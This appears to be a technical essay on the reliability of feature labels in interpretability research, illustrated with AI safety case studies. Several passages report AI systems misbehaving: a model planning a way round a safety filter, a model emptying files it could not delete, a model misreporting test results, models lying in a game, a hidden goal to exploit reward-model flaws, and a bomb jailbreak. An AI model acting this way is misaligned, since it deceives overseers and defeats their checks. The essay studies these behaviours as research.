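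Arora and colleagues next ran the whole pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B, which normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results fit the labels well.

Another group's label, "urgent medication reminders", fitted its effect less well. Switching the group off greatly changed the answers to prompts about medicines, but Arora and colleagues think it mainly helped the model follow instructions. Elsewhere they call the same group "medical pronouns". Measuring effects doesn't guarantee a good label if every prompt is on the same subject, because the explainer can mistake the subject for the group's function.

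Friedman and Song warn that groups of features based on written labels inherit any mistakes in those labels, so their method finds the features related to a fact before anyone labels them. It edits the fact in the model, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looks for features whose activation or influence changes. In tests on 24 edits, the top features from this method raised the new answer more than an equal number of the most influential features did. The most influential features were as good or better at suppressing the old answer.

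### How errors add up

Suppose an explanation of the Dallas answer depends on four labels, "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.9⁴ = 0.656

or about 66%. To be 90% sure of the whole explanation, a researcher would need labels that were each right 97.4% of the time. With labels that were right half the time, the chance would be only 6%. The experts who used DECODE judged about half of one SAE's features to be well explained, though the most influential features on a simple prompt may be easier to label than average.

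Errors are unlikely to be independent, since the same explainer usually writes all the labels. The table shows what could happen when each label is right 90% of the time.

| How the errors fall | All four right | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 66% | 0.01% |
| Always together | 90% | 10% |
| Never more than one at once | 60% | 0% |

When labels tend to be wrong together, an explanation can be more likely to be completely right, but its mistakes are also harder to notice. A wrong label may look odd beside three right ones, but it can seem sensible if the other three share its mistake. For example, an explainer that always mistook words that tend to appear near a concept for the concept itself could produce a plausible circuit made entirely of associations.

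Several features often represent the same concept, which provides some protection against wrong labels. If a group has five features, and its name is right whenever at least three of their labels are, the name will be right 99% of the time. All four names will then be right 97% of the time. This again assumes independent errors. If all five labels share the same mistake, the name will be wrong too. Redundancy also makes interventions harder to interpret, because a small effect doesn't prove that a label is wrong. "Austin" remained Llama's top answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, perhaps because other neurons carried the same information.

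A labeller who expects a certain story can do more damage. Suppose a model identifies the state first for 80 of 100 cities and goes straight from the city to the capital for the other 20. A labeller who always finds a state will report 100 successes, but 20 of the explanations will be wrong. Patel and colleagues' pipeline could be open to this error because it sees the prompt, and GPT-5 mini can surely get from Dallas to Texas without the features. They reduce the risk by requiring group names to come from the features' labels. In the one graph with no features for the intermediate step, the pipeline did not invent a group for it, but one graph is a small test. A stronger test would pair the Dallas prompt with features from a graph about Oakland and check whether the pipeline still found Texas.

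The pipeline also drops groups with no clear connection to the expected reasoning. About 40% of the features in its graphs for the capital questions ended up in no group. Many were probably irrelevant, but a graph needs a count of what it leaves out, like the count of unassignable lines in Corpus Pattern Analysis. The grouped features carry 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer in Birardi and Paulo's version of the Dallas graph, and 30% in the human version. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) likewise describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

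Wrong labels are more common among circuits picked for looking surprising than among circuits in general. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs, used a language model to select ten for review, and found two interesting ones. Suppose that five of 1,000 graphs really are surprising and that wrong labels make 2% of the others look surprising. A search that found every surprising-looking graph would return about 25, and about 20 of those would look surprising only because of wrong labels.

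In one of the two interesting graphs, the prompt ended with a highway that "begins to follow the North". The next word was "Fork", and features for rivers were already active although the prompt had not mentioned water. The model later wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so Patel and colleagues suggest that it was planning ahead. The river labels may well be right, but a road that follows "the North" could also activate river features by association. Switching the features off and checking whether the model still wrote about a river would show whether they affected the later words, but it would not prove that the model had a plan.

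### Correcting the labels in a training corpus

Research on word senses has measured how much harm bad labels can do. Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 choose new senses for all 226,036 labelled words in SemCor, then retrained three older programs that choose word senses, changing only the labels. They tested the programs on a standard set with human labels and on a version of it that other researchers had corrected. The relabelling had not touched either set.

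| Program | Standard test, old labels → new | Corrected test, old labels → new |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% → 81.1% | 77.2% → 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% → 82.4% | 79.3% → 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% → 84.1% | 82.3% → 87.6% |

The gains were 2.4 to 3.4 points on the standard test and 5.3 to 6.2 on the corrected one. Labels from the open model Gemma also improved every program. People had labelled both tests without help from the language models that did the relabelling, so the new labels must have been better on the whole, and the programs had not merely learned to imitate those models.

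Nearly all the improvement came from less common senses. The programs gained 12 to 18 points on words used in a sense other than WordNet's first, but lost between 0.5 and 3.3 points on first senses. The most familiar sense was apparently too common in the old labels. Feature labels based on peak examples may have a similar fault.

The comparison with features is limited in two ways. Bad labels in SemCor made the programs worse because the programs learned from them, but a language model never learns from the labels that researchers give its features, so a bad label misleads only the people who use it. The programs could also average over hundreds of thousands of examples, and still chose the right sense about 80% of the time when trained on the old labels. An explanation with four labels has too few for the errors to average out.

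The experiment does suggest a way to compare two sets of labels when nobody knows the right answers, which is to use both for the same job and see which works better. For features, that job could be a swap. Two explainers could label the same graph, and researchers could use each set of labels to choose which features to amplify, with the same number of features and attempts for each set.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

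If switching off a group of features changes the answer, the group matters causally for that prompt. This alone is weak evidence for the group's label, because almost any large disturbance can stop a model from giving its original answer, such as "Austin". In Birardi and Paulo's standard test on states, suppressing and amplifying labelled features removed the original answer 93% of the time, but doing the same with random features removed it 83% of the time. For books, products and paintings, intervening on random features removed the answer more often than intervening on labelled ones.

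Producing a particular new answer is much harder, so a successful swap is better evidence. It shows that the amplified features carry information about the target, but not that the group's name correctly describes that information. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one about Oakland and found 15 features that they had named "Say (Austin)" in the first and "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. These features may promote state capitals in general, or something broader. Each name suited its own graph, but neither would work as a dictionary entry for these features.

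To choose between descriptions, researchers need prompts for which the descriptions predict different results. Suppose that switching off a group makes "Austin" less likely after the Dallas prompt. The group could represent Texas, the word *Austin* or southern states in general. The table shows what each description predicts for some other prompts.

| Prompt | "Texas" | "say Austin" | "southern states" |
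|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | less "Austin" | less "Austin" | less "Austin" |
| The largest city in Texas is | less "Houston" | no change | less "Houston" |
| The capital of the state containing Savannah is | no change | no change | less "Atlanta" |
| The comic film spy with the surname Powers has the first name | no change | less "Austin" | no change |

The Dallas prompt cannot distinguish between the three descriptions, however large the effect, but each of the other prompts rules out at least one. Researchers can run such tests with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs and lets them set a feature to any value.

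## Safety case studies that rest on feature labels

AI developers now cite features as evidence about whether a model is safe. A wrong label could invalidate conclusions that depend on what a feature means, but not those that depend only on what happens when the feature's activation changes.

### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for its cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning, tried steering with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

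The researchers labelled the ten features only after this. They read the web pages and chats that most strongly activated each feature, had OpenAI's o3 model read them too, and listed the tokens each feature promoted. They called the strongest feature "toxic persona". Its top web passages were usually toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character.

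The most practical result doesn't depend on this label. The feature's rise in activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from the aligned ones. Activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues' explanation depends on the label "toxic persona". They suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the nasty ones. If the feature responds to hostile language regardless of who is speaking, the label is too narrow and the evidence for a character is weaker. Steering gives the label some support, because raising the feature made GPT-4o write like a comically evil character and recommend more illegal acts. It didn't make the model less accurate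 about facts, but raising a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Since several features can produce misalignment, a monitor that tracked only "toxic persona" might miss a model whose bad advice came from another feature.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. They traced these features to a collection of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the persona explanation, but like peak examples, documents chosen for their strong connection to a feature are a selective sample.

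### A hidden goal

For a study of hidden goals, other researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It learned about the flaws from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate and to poems that ended with a verse about the poem. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in ordinary training text, was active almost only on passages about the study or the flaws, and labelled it accordingly.

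Lindsey and colleagues then gave the model 100 short questions and requests in the form of a dialogue between a human and an assistant. The feature was active in all 100. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the flaws. They concluded that the model was "thinking" about the flaws whenever it acted as the assistant.

The weak point is the corpus, because the passages behind the label came from text without such dialogues, while the conclusion is about dialogues. A lexicographer who had never read sports reports could miss a sense of "handbags" in the same way. In a dialogue, the feature might represent the assistant character as changed by later training, and have little to do with the study. If so, the label would describe only one of the feature's uses, and it would be wrong to say that the model always represents the flaws.

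Lindsey and colleagues suppressed this feature together with related ones. The probability of an unrequested verse at the end of a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. In answers to a question about law schools, the share telling users to call the emergency services fell from 42% to 6%, and the share telling them to vote fell from 56% to 0%. The supposed flaws rewarded both kinds of advice. So the features help cause the behaviour, but suppressing features for a changed assistant character might have the same effect. Researchers could check whether suppression also changes ordinary assistant behaviour, such as politeness, which would favour the broader label.

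The model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup mainly through pathways that did not involve the features for the flaws. An auditor who monitored only those features could therefore miss a habit that no longer depended on them.

### "Bomb" and "make a bomb"

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a jailbreak in which the first letters of a phrase spell "bomb". Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the word and began to give instructions, then refused in its second sentence. The researchers had labelled features that respond to bombs in general separately from features that respond to making one. Strongly activating a "make a bomb" feature just after the model wrote the word could make it refuse at once. Activating the general features never raised the probability of a refusal above 6%.

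This fits their explanation that the model had recognised the topic but had not yet connected it with the request for instructions. If both kinds of feature had been labelled "bomb", nobody would have seen the difference. The finer labels led to a prediction that the intervention confirmed.

Steering cannot always separate labels this well. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including unsafe, incomplete and unsupported requests. Yet steering along any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much. Suppose someone labels the direction for incomplete requests "refuses unsafe requests" and tests the label by steering. The wrong label will pass the test because the model will refuse more, just as the label predicts.

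### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it recognises them. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on the model's abilities and risks, examined this possibility. Anthropic compared an early version of the model with the final one and looked for features that had become more active on test scenarios. These included features labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities" and "machine-generated text". A language model wrote most of the labels in the comparison, but people wrote these three, using the tokens each feature promoted and the passages that activated it.

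Anthropic then suppressed ten features and four other directions. It had found the four directions by comparing the model's internal states on contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one. It tested the model on 100 scenarios that tempted it to do something unethical. Without suppression, Claude said that the situation looked like a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them raised misbehaviour to as much as 8% or 9%. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the results.

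Anthropic considers another explanation, which is that the directions may mix awareness of tests with ethics, so suppressing them would directly make the model less ethical. It can't rule this out but thinks it less likely, partly because the passages that activate the features don't seem to be about ethics. The argument therefore depends on the label, and its conclusion would change if the label were too narrow.

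The feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" might respond to wrongdoing within a scenario as well as to signs that the scenario is invented. It promotes "fraud" and "suspicious" as well as "fake", and some of the scenarios involve falsified records or destroyed evidence. If so, suppressing it would make Claude less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not Claude suspected a test. One transcript counts against this, because with the feature suppressed, Claude still wrote that it was violating the rules as it used data marked "do not use". Measuring the feature on reports of real frauds would be a better check.

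Another human-written label, "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", looks too narrow. It belongs to the feature that increased most on a test about financial crimes. Such a test is unlikely to contain much erotica, so the feature may respond to role-play in general, and most strongly to sexual examples. If so, its increase could be further evidence that the model treated the test as fiction, which the label obscures.

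The effect also varied between tests. Suppression caused no misbehaviour in the financial crimes scenarios. In 1,000 unaltered responses from the earlier version of the model, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic therefore draws the modest conclusion that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that even with the most effective suppression it misbehaved less than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4.

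### Silent "deception" features

In the cases so far, researchers drew conclusions mainly from features that were active or whose activation they had changed. Auditors may also want to conclude that a model is honest because its "deception" features are inactive, which is much harder to justify.

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a game where a player with a secret role could win by lying about it. All 38 models lied at least once. In Google's Gemma, the researchers checked features with automated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most were inactive during most of the lies, and only "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered more than 100 features related to deception without stopping the lies, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning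 bananas. The study ran only two to 30 trials per model, and its results are preliminary.

The labels may have been accurate for the passages that produced them. Most web text containing the idea of deception describes it, as in a news report on a false claim or a story of betrayal. A lie usually looks like an ordinary statement. Corpus Pattern Analysis has a separate class for sentences about a word, and feature labels need a similar distinction between text that mentions deception and text that deceives.

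Searching the labels for "deception" may also be the wrong way to find the relevant features. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a cluster of ten connected features, of which "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality" were the most influential. Turning these two down together scored 100%, compared with an average of 46% for the 28 pairs among the other eight. In both studies, features for secrecy were more useful than most of those for deception.

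### Why audits need recall

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive, and a "deception" feature is active on 40% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the honest ones. If the feature is silent, the probability that an answer is deceptive is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.060 / 0.951 = 6.3%

The auditor's estimate started at 10%, so they have learned very little from the feature being inactive. The table compares this feature with one that is active on 95% of deceptive answers.

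| | Active on 40% | Active on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, feature active | 40 | 95 |
| Honest answers, feature active | 9 | 9 |
| Deceptive answers, feature silent | 60 | 5 |
| Honest answers, feature silent | 891 | 891 |
| Chance of deception if active | 82% | 91% |
| Chance of deception if silent | 6.3% | 0.6% |

Both features are good evidence of deception when active, but only the second is good evidence of honesty when inactive. Removing the first feature's false alarms would hardly help, since the chance of deception when it is inactive would still be 6.25%. To lower that chance to 1%, the feature would have to be active on about 91% of deceptive answers.

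This percentage is the feature's recall as a detector of deception. In earlier sections, precision and recall described how well a label predicts activations, so the same percentage would be the label's precision there. Absorption and low sensitivity both reduce this percentage.

Using several features helps if they miss different lies. If three such features had independent misses and false alarms, and all three were inactive, the chance of deception would fall to 2.4%. If they all missed the same lies, it would stay near 6.3%. The labelled features in Gemma were mostly inactive together, which suggests their misses are far from independent.

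Low recall is less serious when the question is whether a model ever lies. If a model tells ten lies and the feature has an independent 60% chance of missing each one, the chance of missing all ten is only 0.6%. But a feature that responds to text about betrayal might miss every lie about a secret role in a game, however many there are.

### Labels as hypotheses

Interpretability researchers would reply that they treat labels as hypotheses, test them by intervention and consider them alongside other evidence. Lindsey and colleagues call their labels very rough. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust the names to fit the results. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used SAE features together with attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that describe another model's internal state in words).

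The published record supports this reply well for "toxic persona" and "make a bomb", and also for the deception features, where tests showed that the labels could not be trusted. The support is weaker for the hidden goal and evaluation awareness, because the interventions there showed that the features matter but did not settle what they mean.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a good example of other evidence correcting a label. A safety filter blocked the model from putting a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way round it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, which might suggest the model knew it was doing wrong. But an activation verbalizer (the newer name for Anthropic's version of an activation oracle) described the model as regarding the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the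 features tracked the circumvention rather than a belief that it was wrong.

The interpretation of a second episode in the same card depends more heavily on one label. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally wrong. If the feature also responds to regret about any imperfect solution, there is much less reason to worry. Steering wouldn't easily settle this, since Anthropic found that features related to transgression encouraged bad actions in some contexts and discouraged them in others.

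Anthropic found the file-emptying episode by flagging training transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, which is a sensible way to handle mentions. People reviewed the most worrying groups. The threshold also keeps false alarms to roughly 1% of ordinary transcripts, as in the invented example, but recall is unknown, and later sorting cannot recover relevant transcripts that were never flagged.

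Newer audits rely less on fixed labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Each token gets its own description, so a feature's two meanings no longer have to share one label. They checked their case studies with independent methods, which is useful because Anthropic warns that such descriptions can include invented details.

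Recall is still a problem. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, an automated investigator read these descriptions for transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In one, the model reported test results for a game, and the descriptions indicated that it knew it had never run the test. The investigator would not have seen a lie that the monitoring missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

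In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a related complaint about the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card's investigator connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the card gives hardly any estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The earlier suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 were at least an attempt at such an estimate.

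### Four checks from lexicography

A lexicographer would ask whether each label came from a random sample, whether someone accounted for every line in that sample, whether a second person labelled the same lines, and what the label was for.

| Label | Random sample | Every line accounted for | Second labeller | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Toxic persona" | no, peak examples | no | partly: people and o3 | yes, to explain misalignment |
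| Reward-model flaws | partly: 100 dialogues not chosen by activation | yes, for the dialogues and the 100 controls | none described | yes, to find a hidden goal |
| "Fake or suspicious content" | no, strongly activating examples | no | partly: a person replaced the automated label | partly |
| "Guilt and shame" | no, peak examples | no | no, but other methods checked similar labels | yes, to monitor training |

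The hidden-goal study came closest to a lexicographer's practice. Lindsey and colleagues counted the feature's activations on text they had not selected for activating it, and they investigated the one exception among the controls. They would have come closer if they had also sorted a random sample of the feature's activations in dialogues.

None of the four cases had two labellers working independently from the same passages. Replacing an automated label edits it but doesn't measure agreement between labellers. Using more models from one developer wouldn't add much independence. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes this point about Anthropic's evaluators, which come largely from the same model family and may agree because they share assumptions.

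A label's purpose matters most for "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic used the label first to describe a change during training and later to argue that the feature had little to do with ethics. Someone labelling the feature for the second purpose would have searched for passages about real wrongdoing. The deception features had a similar problem, because DeLeeuw and colleagues took labels from public tools that nobody had written to catch a model's own lies.

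These checks are too much work to run on every feature in an SAE, but a safety case usually depends on only a few. Sorting 200 passages for each of ten features means reading 2,000 passages, which two people could do in a few days. The passages should come from the kind of text the audit is about, such as dialogues or records of a model performing tasks. Auditors also need a second set of known examples of the concept, collected without looking at activations, because only those can show how often the feature fails to activate when it should.
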